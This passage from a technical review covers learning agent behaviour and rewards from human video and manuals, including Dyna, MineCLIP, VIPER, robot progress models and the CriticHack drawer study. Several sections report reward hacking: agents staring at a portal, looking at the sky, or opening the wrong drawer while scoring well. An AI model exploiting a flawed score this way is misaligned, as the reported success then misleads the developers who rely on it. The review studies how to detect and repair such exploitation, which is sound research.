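Dyna's press release reports that success rose from 20% to 80–90% in precision manufacturing. Topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* points out that this figure is for a single task and that the average reached only 53%. Dyna also calls its result the first true scaling law in robotics powered entirely by human data, but Zheng and colleagues had published one six months earlier. Dyna's contribution was a test on robot recordings that the model had never seen. The model's error in predicting the robots' actions fell from 0.180 to 0.117 as the amount of human video increased a thousandfold.

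Dyna's results seem to conflict with Physical Intelligence's, because human video helped even though Dyna's pretraining contained no robot data. The amount of human video may explain the difference. A policy can learn where the eggs go from fourteen hours of human recordings, but it has to learn how to move from robot data. A million hours with hand tracking may teach much of that skill directly.

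Another Dyna experiment is more relevant to web video, where nobody has tracked the hands. The company kept the labelled video at 50,000 hours and added up to 50,000 hours of unlabelled video, for which the model had to predict only the pictures. The error on unseen robot recordings fell from 0.340 to 0.120, while the error on human recordings didn't improve. In a larger run with 250,000 labelled hours, adding 750,000 unlabelled ones only lowered the robot error from 0.10 to 0.084. So unlabelled video can help a model transfer to a new body, but it helped much less once labelled video was plentiful. The unlabelled footage was also human video of the kind Dyna collects, which is easier to learn from than web clips.

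topicqueue also reports that JD, a Chinese company, found no plateau when it varied its own human video from about 5,300 to 53,000 hours. JD combined the video with more than 8,000 hours of robot demonstrations.

### Turning web clips into target motions

Paliwal and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, turn the 4% of web clips that pass their checks into commands for a robot hand with 22 joints. Their program outlines the hand and the object, estimates the hand's pose in every frame and builds a 3D model of the object from a single frame. It then tracks the object by finding the position and rotation in each frame that best fit the picture while staying close to the previous ones. Since the size of a human hand is roughly known, the program uses it to work out how far away the object is.

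The result is a target motion, which the robot hand can't simply replay because it contains no forces. The program therefore searches for commands in a physics simulator. It tries many slightly different command sequences, favours those that keep the object closest to the target, and repeats with smaller variations. If the first frame places the hand slightly wrong, the simulated robot drops the object at once and the search fails. To prevent this, the simulator holds the object in place for a moment while the robot hand adjusts its grip. It also applies random pushes to rule out grips that merely balance the object on the fingertips.

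On 655 motions reconstructed from web, first-person and AI-generated video, this method succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 25% for the previous best method. Most of the gain came from letting the hand adjust its grip. The test is fairly lenient, since an attempt counts as a success even if the object is almost 10 cm and 29 degrees off target on average. On motions recorded with precise tracking equipment, the method succeeded 81% of the time, so imperfect reconstruction explains only part of the failures.

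The team collected 500 motions that people had checked, 53% of them from internet video, and ran ten of them on a real robot, including whisking, hammering and pouring. They aligned the starting position by hand each time. The method assumes rigid objects and reconstructs only the hand and the object, so it can't account for a shelf in the way or a drawer that slides.

The search produces robot motions that could train a policy, but doesn't itself learn one. Many related projects train the policy with reinforcement learning. A target motion solves the sparse-reward problem, because the simulator can score every step by how close the object is to where it should be. *LUCID* (Gupta and Shi, 2026) combines target motions and reinforcement learning in another way. One model learns from unstructured human videos to predict what should happen next in the scene, and a separate controller for each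 robot learns in simulation to turn that prediction into movements. Because the predictions aren't specific to one body, the same model can direct both a many-fingered hand and a simple gripper.

### Predicting the video first

Training a model to predict video requires no hand tracking or action labels, so the footage can show people from any angle. A kitchen filmed from across the room still shows that a tilted jug pours and a released cup falls. The robot's own data are needed mainly to connect the predicted frames to commands. An inverse dynamics model can do this, as it did for Minecraft, and it is easier to train here because the robot records its own commands.

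The Large Video Planner takes a photograph and an instruction such as "Please pull a piece of tape" and generates a video of a human hand doing the task. Other software then estimates the hand's path in the video and converts it into joint commands for a robot. *Large Video Planner* (Du, 2026) describes a training set of 1.4 million clips that combines human footage from sources such as Ego4D, a large first-person collection, with recordings of robots. The sources it names are research datasets, although it describes the data as internet-scale.

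To test the model on new tasks, members of the public supplied 100 prompts from their own surroundings, such as opening an outdoor gate. The model's videos showed the task being completed 59.3% of the time, compared with 39.3% for the next-best model. This test scored only the videos and used no robot. The team also ran the whole system on two robot arms, which scooped coffee beans and tore off tape without any demonstrations of those tasks. Du reports that it consistently beat vision-language-action models there, but gives no success rates.

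Rhoda AI uses the same idea in a faster loop. *Causal Video Models Are Data-Efficient Robot Policy Learners*, its method post, describes a model that predicts a short stretch of future video from what the robot has recently seen. A separate inverse dynamics model translates the prediction into actions, and the cycle repeats several times a second. Because each new prediction starts from real camera images, mistakes have less time to build up than in a long video planned in advance. According to a RoboPapers podcast episode with the company's researchers, the model was trained on hundreds of years of web video and then needs as little as 20 hours of robot data for a new task.

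Speed is a problem for any system that generates images before it acts. Dyna's full video generator needed about ten seconds to produce three seconds of video from three cameras, until the company trained a faster copy that takes a tenth of a second. DYNA-2 avoids this delay during control because it learns to predict video in training but skips that step when it acts.

Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) compares pretraining on web video with pretraining on video of remotely controlled robots. After fine-tuning, the policies placed objects 16.1 cm from the target with web video and 16.0 cm with robot video. That difference is far too small to matter in 93 pairs of trials, so web video was as useful as robot video in this test. Neither policy was accurate, since a miss of 16 cm is more than twice the width of a tennis ball and would often put the ball beside the box instead of in it.

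Runway labels both policies as trained from scratch, and the comparison covers at most about a thousand hours of video. It is therefore evidence about the type of video, not about how well Praxis-1 performs, because Praxis-1 builds on the company's much larger video models. Three robot makers are testing Praxis-1 on their own machines. In September 2026, Runway promised to release the model's weights in the coming months.

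### How much robot data is still needed

| Project | Human video | Robot data | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 20,854 hours, first-person | 4 hours across 344 tasks, then 20 to 100 demonstrations per test task | NVIDIA and two universities |
| Kareer and colleagues | 14 hours, first-person | A large, varied collection, plus recordings of similar tasks | Physical Intelligence and Georgia Tech |
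| Dyna Robotics | Over 1 million hours, first-person | None in pretraining, then up to 10 hours per task | The company |
| Paliwal and colleagues | Web, first-person and generated clips | None, but a simulator with a model of the hand | A university laboratory |
| Du | First-person clips among 1.4 million | Robot videos in the training set, none of the new tasks | Du's research group |
| Rhoda AI | Hundreds of years, web | As little as 20 hours per task | The company |
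| Runway | Web, amount undisclosed | Amount undisclosed | The company |

Human video reduces the robot data needed for each new task to between a single demonstration and 20 hours. The methods that need the least robot data have other requirements, such as a hundred matched human demonstrations or a simulator that models friction and contact well. In Dyna's shortest case, a pair of robot hands learned to untwist a bottle cap from 13 minutes of data according to the press release, or roughly 10 minutes according to the technical report. The model succeeded half the time.

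The company-run results also depend most on very large amounts of video. Dyna has released no weights, code or training data, so outsiders can't repeat the million-hour run. They could check part of it, because 27 of the 39 sets of robot recordings Dyna used to measure prediction error come from a public dataset.

Training the same policy for the same robot, once on web video and once on an equal amount of first-person video, would show how much the messiness of web video hurts performance. Zheng and colleagues used only first-person recordings, as did Kareer and colleagues, and Runway's comparison was with robot video. Human video may also be useful for more than training the initial policy. In *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used models pretrained on human video to help robots correct their own failed attempts, and average success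 on seven tasks rose from 40% to 81%.

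## Turning video into a reward signal

The approaches described so far use video to train a policy, and much of the work goes into making up for the actions that video doesn't record. A reward model doesn't need those actions, because the agent practises in its own environment with its own controls and the model only scores the resulting footage.

Researchers have built such scores in three main ways. A model can measure how well a clip of the agent matches a written description of the task, how likely the clip is according to a network trained on videos of experts, or how far the agent has progressed through a demonstration. MineCLIP, the reward model of the MineDojo project, takes the first approach and is the best-documented case of a reward learned from YouTube.

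### How MineCLIP learned from narration

Fan and colleagues built MineCLIP's training set from their collection of YouTube videos and transcripts. They searched the transcripts for the names of Minecraft items, blocks and creatures and kept a short passage around each match. They then cut a clip of 8 to 16 seconds around a random moment in each passage. This gave 640,000 pairs of a clip and the words spoken over it, though nobody checked whether the words described what the clip showed.

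One network turns the text into a list of numbers, and another does the same for 16 frames sampled from the clip. Both started from CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with captions, and training adjusted only their last two layers and a new part that combines the 16 frames. For a batch of pairs with clip vectors v and text vectors t, the training objective, known as InfoNCE, is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{i}\left[\log\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot t_i/\lambda)}{\sum_{j}\exp(v_i\cdot t_j/\lambda)}+\log\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot t_i/\lambda)}{\sum_{j}\exp(v_j\cdot t_i/\lambda)}\right]$$

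The dot product of a clip vector and a text vector is large when the two point the same way, and λ sets how sharply the model separates good matches from poor ones. The first fraction is the probability the model gives to a clip's correct transcript out of all the transcripts in the batch, and the second is the probability it gives to a transcript's correct clip.

The other pairs in a batch come from unrelated videos, so the model can usually match a clip of a cow to its transcript just by recognising the cow. It rarely has to tell a player milking a cow from a player walking past one, but a reward for milking depends on that difference.

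### From a similarity to a reward

When the agent practises, MineCLIP compares its latest 16 frames with the description of the task, such as "shear a sheep", and with several wrong descriptions, such as "milk a cow" and "hunt a sheep". It converts the similarities into probabilities that add up to one. If P is the probability of the right description and N the number of descriptions, the reward is

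$$r_t=\max\left(P_t-\tfrac{1}{N},\,0\right)$$

With four descriptions, a random guess gives 0.25. A clip with a probability of 0.6 therefore earns 0.35, and one with 0.2 earns nothing.

Subtracting the guessing level was essential. When Fan and colleagues used P itself as the reward, success at hunting a cow fell from 83.5% to zero, and at milking one from 64.5% to 8.6%. They describe the subtraction as a way to ignore very uncertain estimates. It may also help for another reason. With P as the reward, the agent receives some reward at every step whatever it does, and killing the cow ends the attempt, so the agent loses further reward by succeeding.

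This formula had its own problem with things that don't move. An agent told to find a nether portal (a gateway to another part of the game) could learn to stare at the portal from a distance, since the view already matched the description. For such tasks the team rewarded only the change in probability:

$$r_t=P_t-P_{t-1}$$

Over a whole attempt, these differences add up to the final probability minus the initial one, so staring earns nothing after the first moment. But this version failed on animal tasks, with a success rate of zero at hunting a cow and 7.6% at milking one. The team used the first formula for animals and monsters and the second for finding places, digging and laying carpet. MineCLIP therefore still requires some reward design, because someone has to choose the formula for each kind of task.

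### Practising against the score

The agent learned with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard policy-gradient algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. Good attempts are rare early in training, so Fan and colleagues added self-imitation. They stored every successful attempt, along with failed ones whose total reward was far above the average of those already stored. Every 100,000 steps, they trained the policy by behavioural cloning on this collection, sampling the successes more often. This made learning faster and more stable.

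The MineCLIP team also had to stop the agent from jerking the camera about. PPO chooses actions partly at random, so the footage looked nothing like smooth human play. This made MineCLIP's scores much less reliable, because a reward model trained on YouTube videos is dependable only on similar footage, which an agent that is still learning rarely produces. The team therefore added a penalty for abrupt changes in the policy's action probabilities.

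On the eight tasks with a success test in the game's code, the agent also received a bonus for succeeding. The fair baseline is therefore an agent that gets only the bonus. The table gives success rates averaged over three training runs. MineCLIP's main version uses the order of the 16 frames, and the simpler version averages the frames.

| Task | MineCLIP, main version | MineCLIP, averaging frames | Hand-written reward | Success bonus only |
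|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5% | 6.5% | 62.8% | 0.0% |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5% | 0.0% | 48.3% | 0.3% |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1% | 0.6% | 52.3% | 0.0% |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1% | 0.0% | 41.9% | 0.3% |
| Fight a spider | 80.5% | 60.1% | 87.5% | 47.8% |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3% | 72.3% | 49.8% | 8.8% |
| Fight a zombie pigman | 1.6% | 0.0% | 13.6% | 0.0% |
| Fight an enderman | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
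| Mean | 37.2% | 17.4% | 44.6% | 7.2% |

MineCLIP clearly helped, since agents trained with the success bonus alone averaged only 7% success. Agents guided by ordinary CLIP, without the Minecraft training, did worse than those with only the bonus. They never succeeded at any of the eight tasks, even fighting the spider, which the bonus-only agent beat almost half the time. Fan and colleagues suspect that CLIP's scores mislead the agent because Minecraft's blocky animals look too unlike real ones.

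### Whether MineCLIP matched the hand-written rewards

Fan and colleagues compared the eight success rates for MineCLIP with the eight for the hand-written rewards. They used a paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference is larger than chance would explain. The result was p = 0.40, and they conclude that the two are comparable.

The test doesn't support that conclusion. A high p-value means that the data don't establish a difference, which can easily happen with eight tasks whose results vary so much. The hand-written rewards scored 7.4 points higher on average, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 27 points worse for MineCLIP to 12 points better, so a large disadvantage for MineCLIP is still quite possible.

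The average also depends heavily on a few tasks. MineCLIP was 35 points ahead at hunting cows and 40 and 34 points behind on the two sheep tasks. Results for individual tasks are also noisy. Success at milking a cow, for example, had a standard deviation of 37 points across three runs. The main version beat the hand-written reward on two of the eight tasks. The paper reports three, presumably because it includes the frame-averaging version's result against zombies.

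The comparison understates MineCLIP, which used only the picture, while the hand-written formulas used the game's internal state. MineCLIP also needs only a new sentence for each task, so it can provide a reward for any task, which is useful even if that reward is somewhat worse.

Two further experiments tested how well skills carried over to new situations. In unfamiliar terrain, weather and light, the agent milked cows as often as before (64.8%), but its success at hunting them fell from 83.5% to 55.9%. For a new task, hunting pigs, the team started from an agent trained on all twelve tasks. Its success rate rose from 1.3% to 46.0% after a little practice with MineCLIP's reward. An agent that started from scratch with the same reward and amount of practice never succeeded, so the first agent's existing skills accounted for much of its gain.

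### MineCLIP as its own judge

The game's code has no success test for the other four tasks, so Fan and colleagues used MineCLIP both to reward the agent and to decide whether it had succeeded. The main version's average success rates were 37.4% for finding a nether portal, 33.4% for finding an ocean, 91.6% for digging a hole and 97.6% for laying carpet.

To check MineCLIP's labels, the team had people label 100 successful and 100 failed attempts for each task. The two sets of labels agreed closely, with F1 scores of 98.7% for the portal, 100% for the ocean, 99.4% for the hole and 97.4% for the carpet. A classifier that labeled every attempt a success would score 66.7%. On YouTube clips of more complicated projects, the agreement was less consistent, ranging from 95.9% for riding a minecart to 63.7% for building a house.

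These labels show that MineCLIP can separate clear successes from clear failures. However, an agent trained to raise MineCLIP's score may learn behavior that scores well without completing the task. The reported success rates on these four tasks can't rule this out, because no human judged the trained agents' attempts. The digging and carpet figures may well be right, but they are weaker evidence than the results on the other eight tasks.

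### A score for what is in view

Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, argue that MineCLIP mostly rewards the agent for having the target on screen. Its score was similarly high whenever the target was visible, largely regardless of whether the agent was getting closer to finishing the task. This would explain why hunting is hard for agents trained on it. An animal runs away after the first blow, so the agent has to chase it and needs a reward that rises as the distance shrinks.

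They trained new agents with the official MineCLIP model on eight tasks, four runs each. The agents did well at milking cows (84.1%) and shearing sheep (73.2%) but badly at hunting cows (11.6%), sheep (28.5%), pigs (1.5%) and chickens (0.0%). In the original results, agents did well at hunting cows and badly at shearing sheep. The two groups used different training settings, and Fan and colleagues trained one agent on four tasks at once. Success on a single task evidently depends as much on the training set-up as on the reward model. The new cow-hunting runs also varied widely. Their standard error is almost as large as their average, as it would be if one run succeeded nearly half the time and the other three almost never.

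In the chicken-hunting task, the agent learned to look at the sky. MineCLIP apparently gave this a high score, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to narration that doesn't match the footage.

Their replacement, CLIP4MC, begins with cleaner data. They transcribed the audio again, cut clips at scene changes and discarded the half of the clips that matched their text worst. They then used the size of the target on screen as a stand-in for progress, since an animal looks bigger as the player approaches. A modified version of MineCLIP estimated this size. When the target was small, the training program sometimes replaced the matching clip with a random one, with probability

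$$P_{\text{swap}}=0.5\times\max\left(1-\frac{s}{\tau},\,0\right)$$

where s is the share of the picture the target fills and τ is a threshold. A target at half the threshold size loses its matching clip a quarter of the time, and the model learns to be less confident about distant animals. With CLIP4MC as the reward, agents hunted cows successfully in 39.8% of attempts, sheep in 45.9%, pigs in 30.6% and chickens in 26.1%. On the milking, shearing and fighting tasks the gains were small.

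The improvement on hunting is convincing, partly because the four cow-hunting runs now gave similar results. But an object's size on screen measures only how close the agent is, and a cow looks just as large when the agent stands next to it and does nothing. The agent still has to learn the last step from the game's success bonus, and for a task like building a fence there may be no single object whose size would help.

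### Rewarding predictable behaviour

A different kind of reward model needs no text. Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to predict the next frame of expert videos, then reward the agent when its own next frame is one the network considers likely. Their method, VIPER, uses

$$r_t=\ln p_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)+\beta\, r_t^{\text{expl}}$$

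Here x stands for frames, p is the video network's probability, and the second term is a bonus for exploring, weighted by β.

VIPER includes an exploration bonus because the most likely behaviour isn't typical behaviour. Escontrela and colleagues use the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A thousand tosses will usually give about 600 heads, but the single most probable sequence is all heads. If the reward is the log-likelihood of each toss, an agent that imitated the coin faithfully would average −0.67 per toss, while one that always showed heads would average −0.51. Similarly, an agent rewarded only for likelihood settles into the safest behaviour, which in many environments means holding still. VIPER's agents collapsed into such behaviour when trained without the bonus.

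With the bonus, VIPER came close to expert performance on 15 simulated control tasks, and on seven Atari games it approached an agent trained on the real score. On six robot-arm tasks it did better than an agent trained on the true reward, because that reward came only at the end. In a test with two robot arms, the video network was trained on one arm doing other tasks and the second arm doing the target task, but never on the first arm doing the target task. Its reward was still good enough to train the first arm to do it.

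Several difficulties came from details of the footage. The robot arm accelerates so slowly that neighbouring frames are almost identical, so the network gave high scores to an arm that stayed put, and the trained policies rarely moved it. Using every fourth frame fixed this. In the Atari game Pong, the experts never conceded a point, so the network had only been trained on a scoreboard with zero for the opponent. As soon as the learning agent lost a point, the network rated every later frame as unlikely, and the agent's play became erratic. Covering the scoreboard in the training videos made the policies more stable.

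The footage for VIPER (video prediction rewards) came from agents already trained on the true reward and from planning programs with full access to the simulator's state, not from the web. The results show that likelihood can work as a reward when the videos are clean, show expert behavior and were recorded in the same environment. YouTube players hesitate, make mistakes and cut their recordings, and a network trained on their videos would reward all of that.

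### Following one YouTube playthrough

Four years before MineCLIP, Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues at DeepMind used YouTube videos in *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube* (2018). They chose three Atari games in which points are so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning made almost no progress. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must take about 100 steps through a room of ladders, ropes and a rolling skull to fetch a key before scoring any points.

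"Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube" rewards an agent for progress along a single recording. Comparing pixels fails because YouTube recordings differ from the agent's screen in size, colour and cropping, and often have text or a picture of the player on top. For each game, the paper instead trains a network on three videos of three to ten minutes to give similar vectors to the same moment in different recordings. The network learns without labels, by guessing how far apart in time two frames of a video are, and how far apart a frame and a snippet of sound are. Sound helps in training because the games play distinctive noises at important moments, such as when the player picks up a key, though the agent itself has no sound.

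They then placed a checkpoint every 16 frames along one video, or about one per second. The agent earns

$$r=\begin{cases}0.5 & \text{if } \bar\phi(x_{\text{agent}})\cdot\bar\phi(x_{\text{checkpoint}})>0.5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where φ̄ is the network's vector for a frame, scaled to length one. Only the next two checkpoints count at any time, so the agent has to collect them roughly in order and can't earn more by standing where it already is.

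| Game | Best earlier result | Average human | Video reward only | Video reward and game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,660 | 4,743 | 37,233 | 58,175 |
| Pitfall! | 57 | 6,464 | 54,912 | 76,813 |
| Private Eye | 42,457 | 69,571 | 98,213 | 98,763 |

Aytar and colleagues used ordinary recordings to beat an earlier method that had a demonstrator's exact actions and scores. Their agents also beat the average human, even when they never received the game's own points. When the researchers swapped in two other videos of Montezuma's Revenge, the agents still cleared the first level, so the result didn't depend on a lucky choice of recording.

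This is strong evidence that an agent can solve an exploration problem using a few minutes of YouTube video, in games that suit the method. An Atari level has the same layout every time, so a frame from the recording will match something the agent can reach. A new Minecraft world has different terrain, so the agent would never reach a checkpoint that shows a particular hillside. *Go-Explore* (2019) introduced a search algorithm that later beat the YouTube agents on Montezuma's Revenge without any human video.

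### Progress models for robots

Most of the recent work on learned rewards is in robotics, where a good reward would let a robot improve through practice without a person scoring every attempt. The usual method generalises Aytar's checkpoints, which follow one recording, by training a vision-language model to estimate from an instruction and a video what fraction of the task is complete. The easiest training label to obtain is elapsed time, so in a successful demonstration of length T, the frame at time t gets the label t/T.

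Clock labels assume that the share of time elapsed equals the share of the task completed. Suppose one person picks up a cup at 5 seconds in a 10-second demonstration, and another fumbles and picks it up at 15 seconds in a 20-second one. The same state is labelled 50% in the first video and 75% in the second. Worse, the labels in successful demonstrations never go down, so the model has no examples of progress being lost. *Yuheng* (2026) reports that this makes the model overestimate progress when an attempt stalls or goes backward. Its method instead compares the video with reference pictures of the task's main stages.

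Two models from early 2026 use much broader data. *Robometer* is trained on more than a million robot recordings, including failures, to predict progress and success for every frame and to judge which of two recordings is better. *RoboReward* gives one grade from 1 to 5 at the end of an attempt.

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey and benchmark by Liang, Lin and colleagues (November 2026), tested these models and others on 1,117 videos of real robots. Most of the mistakes in the videos came from the robots' own policies. The researchers recorded second by second which parts of each task were complete, and withdrew credit when the robot undid something. The table shows three of their measurements for a selection of models. The last two columns matter most for a reward. They show how well a model's final scores rank attempts by how much of the task the robot completed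 (1 is perfect), and its F1 score for detecting when progress was lost.

| Model | Correlation with elapsed time in successful attempts | Ranking of finished attempts | Noticing lost progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clock, with no video | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LRM-8B | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| VLAC-2B | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
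| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, given the whole video | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

The first column shows a standard measure for evaluating progress models, but a model that only tracked elapsed time would get a perfect score on it. The best models are useful for ranking whole attempts. Flora-Rewarder and GPT-6.1 Sol, OpenAI's general-purpose model, picked the most complete attempt at a task in at least three quarters of cases, compared with fewer than half for a random pick. None of the models tracks setbacks reliably, and even GPT-6.1 Sol, which did best, missed three quarters of them. In one recording, the robot knocked over the shelf it was putting books on, and two of the nine models shown for that recording ended with a higher score than before the fall.

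Putting the right object in the wrong place looks like success, unlike dropping it, so models can only catch the error by checking the picture against the instruction. Liang and colleagues found that this was the hardest case for models to score during an attempt. None of the models could report when the camera angle hid the relevant part of the scene.

Very little of this field's training data comes from the open web. LRM and VLAC are among the few models in the table known to have used human video, and they are the worst at ranking attempts. However, they differ from the others in too many ways to attribute their poor ranking to human video. LRM's human video comes from the EgoDex headset recordings. Web video probably contributes mostly through the general-purpose vision-language models that these systems build on.

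### How training exploits the errors

An inaccurate reward model does limited harm if it only grades finished attempts. It can do more harm in training, because the algorithm moves the policy towards whatever scores well, including behaviour the model scores highly by mistake. The agent that looked at the sky for chickens is an example that is easy to spot because it fails. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) documents a subtler case in which the agent seems to be improving.

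In one experiment, further training with Robometer as the reward raised a policy's success rate at opening the middle drawer of a simulated cabinet by 10.2 points, from 17.2%. The share of attempts in which it opened the upper drawer instead also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%, which a developer tracking only the success rate would have missed. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. Using RoboReward as the reward had the same effect as using Robometer.

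The explanation takes a little mathematics. If training maximises the reward r while a penalty of strength β keeps the policy near its starting point π₀, the best policy is

$$\pi(\tau)\propto\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where τ is a whole attempt. Every kind of attempt becomes more common or rarer depending on how its score compares with the others. When the penalty is strong, a kind of attempt becomes more common exactly if its average score is above the overall average.

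Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61. The average over all attempts was only 0.32 because most fail early and score low. Since successes and wrong-drawer attempts both score far above average, training increases the share of both and reduces the share of early failures. If β = 0.5 and every attempt received the average score of its kind, successes would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer attempts from 14% to 23%. The measured rates after training were 27% and 25%.

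Robometer ranks successes slightly above wrong-drawer attempts, but that doesn't prevent the problem. It also passed the usual accuracy check, with a random success outscoring a random failure 85% of the time, mainly because most failures are easy to recognise. A success outscored a wrong-drawer attempt only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one. It recognised drawer-opening but not which drawer the instruction meant, much as MineCLIP recognised the cow.

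The trained policies behaved the same way on a real robot arm. In 120 trials per policy, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% before training to 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the simulator's record of completion.

### What helps

Some remedies change how the score becomes a reward. Rewarding only increases in the score stops an agent from staring at a portal, and rewarding each checkpoint only once has a similar effect. These changes remove an incentive to linger but can't correct a model that scores the wrong thing. A gentler optimiser can't correct it either and only slows the damage. In the drawer experiments, wrong-drawer failures kept growing as the policy moved away from its starting point.

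Other projects change the training data. Since most recordings show successes, researchers make failures artificially. ReWiND plays videos backward so that the model learns to lower its score, although a cup being dropped doesn't look like a reversed video of one being picked up. RoboReward cuts recordings short and pairs them with the wrong instruction. These artificial failures teach the model only the mistakes that researchers thought to construct. *Dream2Reward* (2026) avoids them by learning from successful demonstrations what change should come next, then scoring each step by how closely it matches that prediction. Luo and colleagues recommend training on recordings in which the robot does the right thing to the wrong object.

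Luo and colleagues also propose a check to run before training. The developer runs the starting policy a few hundred times, labels the outcomes, and compares the average score of wrong-object attempts with the average score of the attempts they could replace. If the wrong-object attempts score higher, training will probably make them more common. The prediction was correct in all nine of their studies, and the researchers made seven of the predictions before training. In one study, a robot had to stack a red cube with a nearly identical one beside it. The check flagged one of three arrangements, and training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement. Wrong-cube stacks disappeared in the other two.

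When the check fails, a simulator allows a repair. After each attempt, the program returns every object not mentioned in the instruction to its starting position, renders the images again and has Robometer score the new ones. An attempt that opened the wrong drawer then looks like one that did nothing. With this reward, wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points, about as much as with the true completion signal. On the cube task, such failures disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. The repair needs no human labels, but it can't be used for practice on a physical robot because it needs a simulator to move objects back.

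The remaining option is to use the reward model to choose which recordings to train on, which requires much less accuracy. Liang and colleagues conclude that a reward model must be more accurate the harder a policy optimises against it, and that no model they tested is accurate enough to reward a robot moment by moment. But when Robometer, RoboReward or GPT-6.1 Sol ranked the attempts, the top tenth contained about twice the share of complete successes found in a random selection.

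## Turning wiki pages and manuals into guidance

A reward model trained on video may reward an agent for looking at a cow whether or not it milks the cow. A wiki page can supply the missing instruction, which is to use an empty bucket on the cow. To follow it, the agent has to connect the words to what it observes and the buttons it can press. Researchers have used manuals and wikis to provide evidence for choosing between actions, rules to reread in every game, extra rewards, and plans. Large language models have complicated this work since 2023 because their training data already includes much of the web.

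### From words to pixels and buttons

To use the wiki sentence "skeletons shoot arrows", a Minecraft agent has to link "skeleton" to a thin grey figure on the screen and "arrow" to a small streak. "Shoot" is harder to link because it refers to an event that unfolds over several frames and ends with the agent losing health. The agent also has to work out that it should step behind a block and which buttons to press, because the sentence includes neither.

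An agent can learn these links by playing and noticing which words go with which outcomes. Alternatively, a programmer can convert the screen into words beforehand, so that the text and the observation share a vocabulary. Most of the systems below rely on some such conversion, so their results mainly show how useful text is once someone has solved part of the grounding problem.

### Advice as evidence for a move

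*Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (Branavan, Silver and Barzilay, 2014) describes a program that learned to link the text of a manual to the game while playing Civilization II, a strategy game about founding cities and conquering rivals. It used the official manual, which has 2,083 sentences. A player controls about 18 units with about 15 possible actions each, or some 10^21 combinations per turn, so the program chooses each unit's action separately. Before every real turn, it plays 500 simulated continuations of 20 turns and judges each one by the ratio of its own score to its opponent's.

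Five hundred simulations cover few of the possible moves, so the program has to estimate the value of moves it has barely tried. It uses a weighted sum:

$$Q(s,a)=\vec w\cdot\vec f(s,a,y,z)$$

Here s is the situation, a is a candidate action and y is the manual sentence that the program picks as most relevant to both. The labels z mark each word of that sentence as describing an action, a situation or neither. The features f combine all of these. One feature is active when the candidate action is "irrigate" and the sentence's action words include "irrigate". Another is active when the unit is near a city and the sentence's situation words include "city". If simulated games go well after irrigation, the weights w on these features rise.

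The program learns which sentences are relevant and how to label their words from the simulated scores, without human annotation. It relearns its weights from scratch on every turn. Branavan and colleagues found no benefit in carrying them over, possibly because new technologies change the game so much.

They tested the program against the game's built-in computer opponent:

| Version | Won within 100 turns | Won, full-length games |
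|---|---|---|
| Game features only | 17.3% | 24.8% |
| Larger network, no manual | 26.1% | 31.5% |
| Larger network, manual with its words shuffled | 40.3% | Not tested |
| Larger network, real manual | 53.7% | 65.4% |

The shuffled manual, which has the same words in random positions, produced about half of the gain over the version with no manual, so that half doesn't depend on the meaning of the sentences. The network's extra capacity probably explains some of it, and a shuffled sentence can still contain the word "irrigate". The other 13 points are better evidence that the program used the manual's information about the game. The gain in full-length games is 34 points, but without a shuffled version there, it's unclear how much of it comes from the text.

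The manual helped mainly at the start. When the researchers removed it after turn 50, the program still won 53.3% of the 100-turn games. When they mixed the manual with an equal number of sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, the program chose a manual sentence 94.2% of the time in the first 25 turns but only 71.8% over the whole test, probably because the manual was written for beginners and gives little advice on later play. Every version learned to build an army early and rush the opponent's cities.

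This method needs a game that a program can copy and replay thousands of times. A 100-turn game took three hours on a desktop computer.

### Rules that change in every game

Civilization's rules never change, so a program with enough practice could learn them without the manual. *RTFM* (Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2019) prevents this by using a small grid game that draws new rules for every round and describes them in a short document.

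In one round, the goal is to defeat the Order of the Forest. The grid contains a fire goblin, a poison bat, a fanatical sword and an arcane hammer. The document's sentences, in random order, state that goblins belong to the Order of the Forest and that fanatical weapons beat fire monsters. The agent therefore has to pick up the sword, avoid the bat and walk into the goblin. It loses if it uses the wrong weapon or fights the wrong monster. In the next round, goblins may belong to another team and fanatical weapons may beat something else. There are more than two million possible sets of rules, and none of the assignments used for testing appear in training.

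The agent's network, txt2π, lets the text change how it processes the grid:

$$V=\text{ReLU}\big((1+\gamma_{\text{text}})\cdot\text{Conv}(X)+\beta_{\text{text}}\big)$$

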